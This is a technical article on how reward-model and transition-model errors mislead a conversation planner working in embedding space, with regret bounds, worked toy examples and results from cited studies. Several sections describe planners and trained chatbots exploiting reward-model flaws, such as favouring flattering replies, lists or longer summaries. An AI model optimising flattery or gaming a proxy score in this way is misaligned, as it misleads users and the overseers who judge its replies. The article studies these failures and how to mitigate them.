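The number of labels limits how much a planner can gain from comparing more options. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the possible replies as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, as in the winner's-curse calculation. A program that has M pairwise comparisons and can move a KL divergence of at most K from the LLM's usual replies gains no more than

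σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible replies that would be suitable answers to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is the larger, further selection can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to find better replies.

The limit set by the labels depends on the logarithm of their number, so raising it substantially takes many more labels. With p = 1, the limit is 3.9σ for a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ for a million, so a thousand times as many labels raises it by 38%.

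Aouad and colleagues tested this form with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward and fitted better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. This supports the general shape, but a builder can't use it to choose a safe K for a particular planner without knowing the constants, and p has no obvious value for conversations in semantic space.

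### Why a low average error doesn't guarantee a good choice

Regret is the true reward lost by using one method of choosing instead of a better one. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that a reward model's low error on held-out data does not guarantee low regret.

Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the LLM's ordinary replies to a prompt. Best-of-N makes any particular reply at most N times as likely as ordinary sampling does, so the mean squared error on the chosen replies can be as high as Nε². Their root-mean-square error can therefore reach ε√N. In the example with 1% overrated replies, ε is 0.1, so at N = 100 this limit is 1, the full width of the 0-to-1 range of true rewards.

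A small N has the opposite disadvantage, because the sample may contain no good reply. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, the regret is at most

C × ln(1/ε)/N + ε√N

as long as N is large enough for the first term to be small. C measures how rare the better replies are. If the ideal choice is always one particular reply that the LLM writes 1% of the time, C is 100. Increasing N shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. Huang, Block and colleagues also construct problems in which the regret really does grow like ε√N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the second term isn't just a weakness of the proof.

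No cleverer selection rule can remove the problem entirely. For any rule that works from the LLM's samples and the reward model's scores, and any value of C from 16 up to the largest the LLM allows, some true reward function leads to a regret of at least

¼ × ε√C

With ε = 0.1 and C = 100, that is a quarter of the reward scale. The replies that matter most are rare and barely affect the average error, so the model can be badly wrong about them.

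These proofs cover the worst case, in which the true reward and the errors are chosen to cause as much damage as possible. A real reward model may make its mistakes elsewhere. The error in the proofs is also measured on replies sampled from the LLM, whereas a planner in semantic space scores simulated states. A reward model with an average error of 0.1 can therefore produce either a very good planner or a poor one.

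A limit on the reward model's largest error would limit how much value the planner can lose. Suppose the transition model is exact and no score is wrong by more than δ. Under SCOPE's difference rule, the weights on the later scores add up to 1, so each candidate's value is also wrong by at most δ, apart from an error in the starting score that all candidates share. In the worst case, the planner overrates the reply it chooses by δ and underrates the best one by δ, so the chosen reply is worse than the best by at most 2δ. But a held-out test can't establish δ, because it samples only some of the points the planner might reach.

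### Searching several steps ahead

SCOPE chooses among only five replies, which limits ε√N to 2.2ε for that choice. But the search also chooses replies inside the simulation, and with five options at every simulated turn, there are 125 sequences of three replies and 3,125 sequences of five. Tree search favours branches with high averages, so it visits overrated branches more often, which raises the estimate for the candidate that leads to them. This effect is small with about three rollouts per candidate, but it grows when the planner is faster or has more time.

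Evidence on search over several steps comes mainly from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tests beam search, in which an LLM writes several possible next steps, a learned verifier scores the partial solutions, and only the highest-scoring ones continue. One kind of verifier predicts whether a partial solution will end in the right answer, like a RUDDER-style forecast. Another scores the correctness of each step, more like a per-turn reward.

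The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the share of problems solved with beam search and the share solved by writing complete solutions independently, for the forecasting verifier and a seven-billion-parameter LLM. A problem counts as solved if at least one finished solution is right.

| Problems from MATH | One finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 | −3.1 |
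| Hardest level | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Hardest level, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The verifier helped the search when the budget allowed one solution but hurt it when the budget allowed 32. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, every step had at least one usable partial solution, but at some step the verifier ranked all the usable ones too low for the search to keep. The harm was largest on problems unlike the training data, which is a concern for a planner that simulates unusual conversations.

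The comparison favours independent sampling because only one of its 32 finished solutions needs to be correct, and nobody has to identify which. A chatbot sends a single reply, so it would still need a way to choose. Beam search also discards paths permanently, while SCOPE's tree search has a term that sends it back to replies it has rarely explored. The study therefore shows that a learned score can remove good options from a search, but not that a conversation planner would do better without a learned score.

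### Harmless errors and the effect of more rollouts

Some reward model errors don't change which candidate is chosen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score preserves the ranking, however many candidates there are. Multiplying every score by the same positive number is also harmless if the planner maximises only that score. Other changes that preserve the ranking of states are safe for best-of-N but not for a planner, whose choice also depends on how much the scores differ.

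Wahi also argues that the damage doesn't depend only on how far a search moves from the LLM's usual replies. A search can move far in a direction where the scores remain accurate, or stay close and still concentrate on a common reply that the reward model scores too high. Limiting the planner to five ordinary candidates therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

Rewards vary between rollouts from the same reply because each rollout samples different user answers. Averaging k rollouts divides the standard deviation of this sampling noise by √k, but it doesn't reduce a reward bias that affects all the rollouts from a reply in the same way. Suppose five replies are equally good, the rewards of single rollouts from a reply have a standard deviation of 0.6, and the biases have a standard deviation of 0.2 across replies.

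| Rollouts per reply | Sampling noise | Reward bias | Expected overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The first hundred rollouts halve the overestimate, and the next 9,900 hardly change it. Averaging over rollouts partly cancels reward errors that vary randomly between simulated states, but it doesn't cancel an excessive weight on flattery, because a flattering reply tends to lead to flattering states in every rollout.

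When the biased score is higher for the worse reply, reducing the noise makes the planner choose that reply more often. In the toy example, B's predicted score is 0.16 higher than A's. If single rollouts vary around these scores with a standard deviation of 0.6, a planner that averages three rollouts per reply chooses B 63% of the time, and one that averages a hundred chooses it 97% of the time. The average true reward falls from 0.56 to 0.32.

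Chen and colleagues saw no such decline with SCOPE. Its rewards increased when they allowed a few more seconds of planning, which suggests that sampling noise was still the larger problem at those budgets. But they scored the finished conversations by message length and harm rating, so their curves could have shown a planner exploiting its network's mistakes about length, but not one exploiting errors in the labels.

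## Errors at predicted points that match no real conversation

In the last toy example, the planner chose badly because the transition model predicted a flattery value of 2.0, although no real conversation goes above 1. A planner in semantic space can make this mistake because it scores vectors, some of which correspond to no text. Builders usually fit and test the reward model on embeddings of real conversations, so neither step constrains its score at other points. A planner that simulates text can't make quite the same mistake, because it only scores text that someone could have written.

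*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) describes the problem in a simple video game, where a bullet earns 20 points for hitting the middle of a target and 10 for hitting it elsewhere. A transition model that predicts each pixel from a small patch around it can't always account for the bullet, so it sometimes draws an explosion that the game never shows. Data from the game doesn't include the right reward for such an image, and even a reward function that is exact for every real image could return any number for it. Talvitie suggests that the best reward for planning is 20, the reward for the real event that the faulty image stands for.

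A predicted vector should get the same score as the conversation it represents. SCOPE reuses Llama Guard 2's weights, so its harm score is exact on real text, but the classifier's training does not ensure correct scores for vectors predicted by a transition model.

### Why good transitions can have wrong scores

While building SCOPE, Chen and colleagues trained the transition model only to predict the next embedding. The predicted transitions looked good, but the predicted harm score often differed from the true one. They don't report how often or by how much the scores differed.

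A loss based on distance penalises transition errors of the same length equally, even though they can change the score by very different amounts. With a linear score, a transition error e changes the score by η · e, where η is the weight vector. Suppose both vectors have length 1. An error that points along the weights changes the score by 1. If the error points in a random direction, its squared length is spread evenly, on average, over the space's 4,096 dimensions, so the typical (root-mean-square) change is 1/64, or about 0.016.

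Comparing directions doesn't reveal the problem either. Suppose a turn moves the conversation by a vector of length 1, and the predicted movement has the same length and a cosine of 0.95 with the true one. The error has a length of 0.32. If the error points in the same direction as the weights, the true turn lowers the score by 0.16 and the predicted turn raises it by 0.16.

A transition model can also get the scores wrong when its overall prediction error is small. Chen and colleagues rescaled each number in the embedding to a standard deviation of 1 before training. If the 4,096 numbers varied independently, the direction that determines the score would account for about 0.02% of the total variance. A model could predict everything else perfectly, miss every change in the score and still explain 99.98% of the variance. The direction's actual share is probably larger, because the classifier's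 training should have made harmfulness a prominent feature of its embedding.

In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) measured a similar effect in simulated physical tasks. They trained a decoder to read an object's position and other physical quantities from real embeddings, then applied it to predicted ones. In a block-pushing task, the distance between the predicted and real embeddings had almost no correlation (0.012) with the extra decoding error on individual transitions. The correlation was higher, from 0.34 to 0.59, in a task whose physical state had only two dimensions. When the two measures were averaged over each model, their correlation was 0.85, so distance can help compare transition models but is of little use for judging a single prediction.

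### Predictions that are too short or too scattered

Chen and colleagues built SCOPE's transition model in two ways. One was an ensemble of four networks, each trained from different starting weights on a different split of the data. The other was a mixture density network, which outputs 256 bell-shaped distributions with a probability for each and samples its prediction from them.

The ensemble predicted the direction of movements well but underestimated their length, probably because each network learned the average of many possible continuations. If two equally likely movements have length 1 and are at right angles, their average has a length of 0.71. If half of users reply that their problem is solved (a solution value of 1) and half reply that it isn't (0), the average is 0.5, which matches neither reply.

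For a linear score, this average is harmless at first, because the score of the average equals the average of the scores. A nonlinear score of the averaged point can be wrong. For example, if the reward is 1 for a solution value above 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the true average reward is 0.5, but the averaged point scores 0. With either kind of score, the next prediction starts from a state that no user is in.

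The mixture network's movements were about the right length, but their directions were more scattered. Its distributions add independent noise to each number in the embedding. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 4,096 numbers has a total length of about 6.4, but typically changes a linear score by only 0.1 if the weights have length 1. In real embeddings the numbers vary together, so independent noise can move a point far from the embedding of any text while changing the score only slightly.

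SCOPE generally did better with the ensemble than with the mixture network when the reward was harmlessness, and about equally well with either when the reward was message length. Chen and colleagues suspect that the mixture network trained less reliably. Another possible reason is that the harm score is linear, so the ensemble's averaged predictions give roughly the right average score directly, while the mixture network's random draws have to be averaged over many rollouts.

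Both models predicted the chatbot's replies better than the users' answers, which vary more. This is a problem for a reward based on the length of the user's messages, because it depends on the turns the models predict worst. Falsely high scores at predicted points can't explain SCOPE's good test results, though, because those results come from scoring the finished text.

### How errors build up over a rollout

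After the candidate reply, SCOPE makes one prediction for each user answer and each later reply, so a four-turn rollout takes seven predictions in a row. Each prediction starts from the previous one and carries its error forward.

Suppose each prediction adds a new error of length ε and multiplies the error it inherits by L. In the worst case, where all the errors point the same way, the total after n predictions is

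ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1))

The table shows this total for ε = 0.1.

| Turns | Predictions | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.29 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 3.22 |

All three models are equally accurate over one step, but only the first is still fairly accurate after six turns. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes several ways to reduce this build-up of prediction error and concludes that none eliminates it.

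SCOPE's reward rule makes late errors especially important. With γ = 0.9, it gives the four states reached in a four-turn rollout weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.729, so nearly three-quarters of the weight falls on the last state, where the most error has accumulated.

### EmbedPlan: prediction with and without real states

*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* provides the most detailed evidence about chained predictions from text embeddings. It tested its transition model, EmbedPlan, on nine classical planning domains, not on conversations. In one domain, Ferry, a boat carries one car at a time between locations. Short sentences describe each state, and every action has a definite result.

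EmbedPlan predicts a state in four steps:

1. A frozen LLM, usually Llama-3.3-70B, turns the descriptions of the state and the action into vectors.
2. Two trained networks shorten each vector to 128 numbers.
3. A small transition network predicts the 128-number vector of the next state.
4. The program searches a list of real states and returns the one whose vector has the highest cosine with the prediction.

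Training uses two losses. The first moves the prediction closer to the true next state than to other states. The second compares the predicted results of different actions in the same state, and trains the prediction for the action actually taken to be the closest to what really happened. A planner needs the second loss because it has to distinguish the effects of its options. Without it, top-five accuracy on new problems fell from 54.6% to 35.3%.

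In the main tests, the program ranked 128 candidate states, one of which was correct. The table shows how often the correct state was among the top five.

| Test data | Top-five accuracy |
|---|---|
| New transitions from problems seen in training | 99.7% |
| New problems in a domain seen in training | 54.6% |
| A new domain, after training on the other eight | 9.2% |
| A new domain, after training on one other | 6.6% |
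| Guessing | 3.9% |

Part of the drop from 99.7% to 54.6% reflects harder candidates. In the first test, the wrong candidates came from the whole domain, while on new problems they came from the same problem and resembled the right answer more closely. Predicting no change at all reached 73.7% on the easier first test in three of the domains. The results for new domains are still close to guessing, so a transition model trained on general chat may work poorly on, say, insurance claims.

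The study traces much of this limit to the embeddings. Each one averages over a long description, so changing one fact barely changes it. With one encoder, the embeddings of consecutive states had cosine similarities of 0.997 to 0.999, and listing the same facts in a different order moved the embedding further than a real action did. On new problems, when the correct state was not in the top five, the highest-ranked state typically differed from it in only one to three facts. In a refund conversation, one such fact could be whether the money arrived.

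For multi-step prediction, the study compared starting each next step from the true state, from the real state nearest to the last prediction, and from the raw prediction. The table shows how often the top-ranked of 1,000 candidates was correct on Ferry problems seen in training.

| Step | True state | Nearest real state | Raw prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 94.4% | 52.4% |
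| 3 | 94.2% | 92.4% | 20.9% |
| All steps | 95.3% | 94.2% | 68.3% |

The raw predictions quickly moved away from real states. Their cosine similarity to the nearest real state was 0.83 after one step and about 0.55 after that. Accuracy on Logistics, a delivery domain, was 69.0% with real states and 40.0% without them. The test sequences averaged 2.2 steps, so these results don't show that using real states keeps a long rollout accurate.

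SCOPE continues from raw predictions, as in the last column. These percentages don't apply to SCOPE, because its transition model is different and its planner needs only a useful ranking of replies. But they show that a model with excellent one-step accuracy can fail by the third step.

### Training the models to get the reward right

Chen and colleagues' remedy was an auxiliary loss, which trains the transition model to predict the harm score as well as the embedding. For a transition model trained on squared error, a simple version is

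|ẑ − z|² + α × (η · ẑ − η · z)²

where z is the real next embedding, ẑ is the predicted one and α sets how much errors in the score count. If η has length 1 and α is 4,096, a random error costs as much through its effect on the score as through its length. With α = 1, the second term would add only 0.02% to the cost of such an error.

*VPFlow* (2026) trains the transition model to predict points with the right value, even if those points don't match real embeddings. In a simulated maze, this model's predictions were much further from the real embeddings than those of a model trained to match them, but the values at its predicted points were more accurate and the agent reached its goal.

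Making predicted points match real ones more closely may help planning little after a certain point. In Cheung and He's block-pushing task, the first pass of extra training cut the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Four more passes cut the remaining error by 11%, but success stayed between 93.6% and 94.7%. Across the fifteen models saved after the first pass or later, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. Each evaluation had only 50 test cases, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

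Training for the reward ties the transition model to one score, so a builder who changes the reward has to train the model again. The model also learns to reproduce the score's mistakes. If the reward model overrates flattery, for example, the auxiliary loss trains the transition model to match the inflated scores.

The reward model can be adapted instead. Talvitie proves that the average error in a reply's estimated value is at most

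Σ γ^(t−1) × E|R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)|

where sₜ is the real state after a series of actions, zₜ is the predicted state after the same actions, and R and R̂ are the true and learned rewards. The sum can be zero even if every predicted state is wrong, as long as its reward is right. This suggests a way to train the reward model. The builder starts the transition model from a logged conversation, gives it the replies that the chatbot actually sent, and labels each predicted point with the reward of the real conversation at that turn.

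The proof assumes that each action has only one possible result, but users can respond to the same reply in different ways. Suppose half of users say their problem is solved, and the transition model predicts this half the time. Half of the predicted "solved" responses are then paired with a real "unsolved". The reward model learns a score of 0.5 for both "solved" and "unsolved" predictions. This is the right average for the chatbot's reply, but it doesn't distinguish simulated conversations that are going well from those that are going badly.

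Evidence for training on predictions is mixed in other fields. In *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026), a decoder trained on simulated states performed better only when the planner ran its simulations differently from those in training. *SkipWorld* (2026) trains a transition model for visual navigation. The model starts later predictions from its own earlier ones, as it must during planning, so that it can learn to recover from its errors.

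### Replacing predictions with real conversations

Based on EmbedPlan's method, a planner could replace each predicted vector with the embedding of the nearest logged conversation. This brings the rollout back to points where the reward model has been tested, and the builder can read the conversation at each step. If that conversation has a label, the planner can use the label instead of the learned score.

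In the last toy example, with weights of 0.8 for the solution and 0.4 for flattery, reply B scored 1.04 and reply A scored 0.88. If the nearest real conversation to B is at (0.4, 0.9), replacing B with it lowers the score to 0.68, and the planner correctly chooses A. But the weight on flattery is still wrong. If A were at (0.7, 0.2), it would score 0.64, and the planner would choose the replacement even though A solves more of the problem.

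This is harder with conversations than with Ferry because EmbedPlan's list always contained the true next state, while a log almost never contains the exact conversation that comes next. In the nearest logged conversation, the refund may have arrived when the current user's hasn't, and the rollout would then continue from the wrong outcome. Two candidate replies may also lead to points so close together that both get the same replacement. The planner then gives the two replies equal values, even if the difference between them mattered.

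Searching for the nearest real conversation also takes time. Comparing one prediction with a million stored embeddings of 4,096 numbers each requires about four billion multiplications, and a four-turn rollout needs seven such searches. An approximate index is faster but sometimes misses the nearest conversation. A builder could instead keep the raw prediction and lower its score when it is far from the data, a form of uncertainty penalty covered in the next section.

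### How far ahead to look

Shorter rollouts give errors less time to grow, but they can end before the later turns that make a reply worth choosing. SCOPE did poorly at small search depths and stopped improving at a depth of about four turns. The gains may have stopped because the test conversations lasted only five turns, which left little more to predict, or because less accurate predictions offset the benefit of looking further.

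Planning can fail even with perfect predictions if the rollout is too short. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced a learned model with the real simulator in robot tasks, and planning still failed when the target lay beyond the five simulated steps.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose one of two replies is better but its advantage appears gradually, while the errors in their predicted values are independent and grow with depth.

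| Depth in turns | Advantage visible so far | Standard deviation of each error | Chance of choosing the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 71% |

Here the planner should look two turns ahead, although more of the better reply's advantage is visible after six. A RUDDER-style forecast of the final result would help. If it raised the advantage visible after two turns from 0.20 to 0.25 without increasing the error, the planner would choose the better reply 88% of the time.

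## Making the planner cautious about uncertain rewards

A planner can protect itself against some reward errors by trusting a score less where the reward model has little evidence for it. Instead of the predicted reward, it compares a cautious score:

cautious score = predicted reward − κ × uncertainty

The uncertainty estimates how wrong the predicted reward could be at that point, and κ sets how heavily to penalize it. Large overestimates are more likely where labels are scarce, so penalizing uncertainty there should prevent some of the planner's worst choices.

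The reward model's error is unknown during planning, so the builder has to estimate the uncertainty. The estimate can come from the covariance of the labelled data, from disagreement among several reward models, or from the error of a network trained to predict the features of typical replies.

### Distance from the labelled data

For a linear reward model, Zhu and colleagues derive the uncertainty from the labelled pairs. A finite set of labels never determines the weights exactly. It leaves a range of weight vectors that fit about equally well, and the cautious score of a reply is the lowest score that any of them gives it. This lowest score is

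η · z − κ√(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z)

Here z is the embedding, η denotes the fitted weights, and Σ is the average of ΔΔᵀ over the labelled pairs, where Δ is the difference between the two embeddings in a pair. Moving in a direction where labelled pairs differed a lot adds little to the penalty, because Σ is large in that direction.

In the toy example, the planner chose the very flattering reply B over the better reply A. Suppose every labelled pair contains one conversation that solves the problem and one that doesn't, and their flattery values typically differ by about 0.32. If the differences in problem-solving and flattery are unrelated, Σ has 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The uncertainty is then √(1.0²/1 + 0.2²/0.1) = 1.18 for A and √(0.3²/1 + 2.0²/0.1) = 6.33 for B.

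| Reply | Solution | Flattery | True reward | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Cautious score (κ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.04 | 6.33 | 0.41 |

The planner now chooses A. Nearly all of B's penalty comes from its flattery value of 2.0. B's cautious score is what it would score with weights of about 0.80 on the solution and 0.08 on flattery, and those weights are still consistent with the labels.

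Any κ above 0.03 corrects this choice, but a large κ causes other mistakes. For example, a reply at (0.9, 1.0) flatters the user heavily but nearly solves the problem, and its predicted reward is 1.12. A plain reply at (0.6, 0.1) has a predicted reward of 0.52. Once κ exceeds 0.23, the planner rejects the first reply because it is unusual, although it is better by 0.3.

### When the cautious estimate has a guarantee

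If the range of plausible weights includes the true ones, a cautious score is never higher than the true reward. The chosen reply is therefore worth at least its cautious score, which is at least as high as the best reply's cautious score. The best reply's cautious score falls short of its true reward by at most twice its penalty. The planner therefore loses at most

2κ√(z*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ z*)

where z* is the embedding of the best reply. The κ that this argument needs shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), as in the earlier sample-size bound.

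The coverage condition requires the square root to stay bounded, so the labelled pairs must vary in the directions that describe the best reply but don't have to cover the bad replies. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor when coverage is equally good.

Choosing the action with the highest plain estimate has no such guarantee. In Zhu and colleagues' four-action example, the best action is worth 0.1 and two bad ones are worth −0.9 and −1.0. A single weight makes those two actions bad, and only one of the n labels provides evidence about it, because the rest compare the two bad actions with each other. That one label favours the worse action 27% of the time. The fitted weight then has the wrong sign, and a planner that uses it usually picks a bad action.

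With 1,000 labels, the uncertainty is about 32 for the bad actions and 1 for the best one. The cautious estimate therefore penalises the bad actions heavily, and its expected loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This result assumes that the reward is linear and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward.

The guarantee can also be too weak to help. In the toy example, the plausible weights include the true ones, (1, 0), only if κ is at least 0.24. At that value, the planner wrongly rejects the reply at (0.9, 1.0). The bound on the loss is about 1.6, more than the whole range of true rewards, so it doesn't rule out this mistake. A smaller κ chosen by testing may work better, even though it has no guarantee.

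### Measuring from the current conversation

The formula measures distance from zero, which causes trouble if some part of the embedding never varies within a pair. For example, the earlier coordinate that is 1 in conversations about tax and 0 in all others never differs between two replies to the same context, so Σ has a zero there and no inverse. The builder can add a small number to the diagonal, such as 0.001, but this adds 1/0.001 = 1,000 under the square root for every reply in a tax conversation. The uncertainties of A and B become 31.6 and 32.2, which are so close that the planner chooses B again.

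Zhu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a reference vector from z before computing the penalty. They suggest using the most common vector in the data. For a planner, the embedding of the current conversation seems a better choice. The tax coordinate then cancels while the conversation stays on tax, but counts in full towards the penalty if a rollout changes the subject.

This also limits the damage from arbitrary constants. In the earlier example, a constant of +3 made the planner switch from a lamp refund to the user's tax return. The penalty for changing the subject is about 0.1 × √1,000 = 3.2, which cancels that advantage. The same penalty would also discourage a change of subject that the user needed, so labels that compare subjects are still the better remedy.

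### Disagreement among reward models

The covariance formula applies to a linear score. For a neural network, a builder can train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. A common cautious score is the average minus the standard deviation.

Suppose five models all give the solution a weight of 0.8 but give flattery weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Their average scores for A and B are still 0.88 and 1.04, but the standard deviation is 0.04 for A and 0.40 for B. The cautious scores are 0.84 and 0.64, so the planner chooses A. The penalty works only if the models make different mistakes. If the weights on flattery ranged only from 0.37 to 0.43, the standard deviation for B would be about 0.04 and the planner would choose B.

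Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the models' mistakes differ. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy as a reward model for three tasks, which were answering helpfully, summarising Reddit posts and summarising news accurately. They did this five times per task with a new seed each time, giving 25 reward models of each size for each task.

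The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 replies to a helpfulness or Reddit prompt, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same replies.

For the largest models on the Reddit task, a single reward model picked summaries that beat ordinary ones 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they shared a pretraining run and to 90% when they came from different runs. Subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly with the smaller models on this task, but the plain average usually did as well or better. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual models' errors rather than from subtracting the standard deviation.

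All the members of an ensemble can still overrate the same feature. Lists made up about 8% of the replies in the helpfulness data, but after Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to maximise the ensemble's score, about half of its replies were lists. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves replies into regions where every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong way. The models agree there, so the estimated uncertainty is low.

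A short calculation shows how misleading agreement can be. If each of m models has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average has an error variance of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

but the variance among the models is only σ²(1 − ρ). With ten models and ρ = 0.9, the average is typically wrong by 0.95σ, while the models differ by only 0.32σ. The spread understates the error by a factor of three, and adding more models hardly helps.

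This problem may be worse for a planner in semantic space, because all its reward models take the same embedding as input. If the embedding barely records whether the refund arrived, no member of the ensemble can supply it. Using a different embedding for each member would make their errors more varied, but each embedding would need its own transition model.

Each model trained on same-context comparisons can also end up with its own arbitrary constant for tax. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the median or minimum across models meaningless, so they add a term to the loss that pushes the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. For a planner, this term has the same drawback as training on winners and losers separately, so ratings or comparisons across contexts remain the better way to fix the constants.

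### Ensembles of small models

Training several LLMs as reward models takes a lot of compute, but training an ensemble of small models on frozen embeddings takes little. For *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun and colleagues trained 12,000 small models. Half were LightGBM models, which took 4.9 hours in total on a server with 128 processor cores, or about three seconds each. The other half were small neural networks, which took 17.3 hours, or about ten seconds each.

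Each ensemble averaged ten models. The tasks, label error rates and amounts of data were the same as in the earlier comparison with fine-tuned LLMs. Ensembles chose better replies than single models, and LightGBM generally gained more from ensembling than the networks did. The gains shrank as the label error rate fell, and were smallest at about 5%.

This pattern makes sense if averaging mainly cancels label noise, since cleaner labels leave less noise to cancel. The experiment doesn't test a cautious score, because Sun and colleagues averaged the predictions without subtracting a penalty. It also can't show whether an ensemble corrects label error, because the golden model again supplied both the labels and the test scores.

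### Error in predicting familiar features

*From Curiosity to Caution* estimates uncertainty with one extra network. In reinforcement learning, "curiosity" methods train a network to predict some features of each state and reward a program for reaching states where the prediction is poor, since those are probably new. *From Curiosity to Caution* reverses the sign and penalises poor predictions:

1. Sample an LLM's ordinary replies to a set of prompts. They need no labels.
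2. Run the frozen reward model on each reply and record the features computed by one of its hidden layers.
3. Train a smaller network to predict those features from the prompt and reply.
4. When choosing among new replies, subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward.

The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter LLM, and the OASST reward model to choose among up to 512 answers. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K's school maths problems. MATH-500 has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard has varied reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at N = 512, with the best result at any N in brackets.

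| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, the best method was to ignore the reward model and pick the answer with the most predictable features. This suggests that using the reward model made the choice of answers worse there, and that the penalty only partly offset its errors.

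Two examples in the paper suggest how the penalty helps. In one, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In the other, the penalty raised a short, correct solution in the requested format from 976th to first. The penalty favours familiar formats, which helps when the prompt specifies a format and familiar answers tend to be right. In conversation, it could favour stock apologies over an unusual question that would solve the user's problem. All three benchmarks test reasoning, so the size of any benefit in conversation is unknown.

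Predicting features from a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model gave a best accuracy of 74.9% on GSM8K at N = 512, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features in the same set of tests. A predictor with lower error isn't necessarily better. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the error of the simpler ones but gave lower accuracy, 78.4% to 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%. A very good predictor can also reproduce the features of strange replies, which then get little penalty.

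A planner in semantic space could use a hidden layer of its own reward network as the predictor's target. The predictor would train on embeddings of real conversations, so a large error at a simulated point would suggest that the point resembles no real conversation. This training needs no labels, so a builder can use the whole log.

### Applying the penalty during a search

If the builder uses the cautious score in SCOPE's difference rule, the penalties cancel just as the scores do. Without a discount, only the penalty at the last state affects the choice. A rollout can then pass through states unlike any labelled conversation and return to familiar ones without being penalised for them, although the transition model's predictions may be unreliable from the first unfamiliar state onward.

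The builder can apply the penalty outside the difference rule. Adding it up over turns would favour short conversations, because every extra turn would increase the total. Subtracting only the largest penalty along the path avoids this, but one bad prediction can then make the planner reject a good reply.

Noise in the predicted vectors can also dominate the penalty. With 1,000 labelled pairs and a 4,096-number embedding, the labelled data doesn't vary at all in at least 3,096 directions. Suppose the builder adds 0.01 to the diagonal of Σ and the transition model adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number. The noise in those directions alone produces an uncertainty of about √3,096 = 56, whatever the reply contains. The difference between A and B almost disappears, as it did with the tax coordinate.

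Computing the penalty from only the 64 directions in which logged conversations vary most removes most of this noise, but also removes any penalty for prediction errors in the other directions. A builder can compare the penalties at predicted points with those at the real states that followed in the log. If nearly all predicted points have much larger penalties, the penalty is mostly measuring the transition model's noise.

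### Wrong labels and HARVE

A penalty for uncertainty doesn't correct a label that measures the wrong thing. In the first toy example, thumbs-up ratings led to weights of 1 and 0.5, which put the flattering reply at (0.4, 0.7) ahead of the better, plain one at (0.6, 0.1). With the same Σ as before, more ratings change the planner's choice:

| Labelled pairs | κ | Cautious score of plain reply | Cautious score of flattering reply |
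|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

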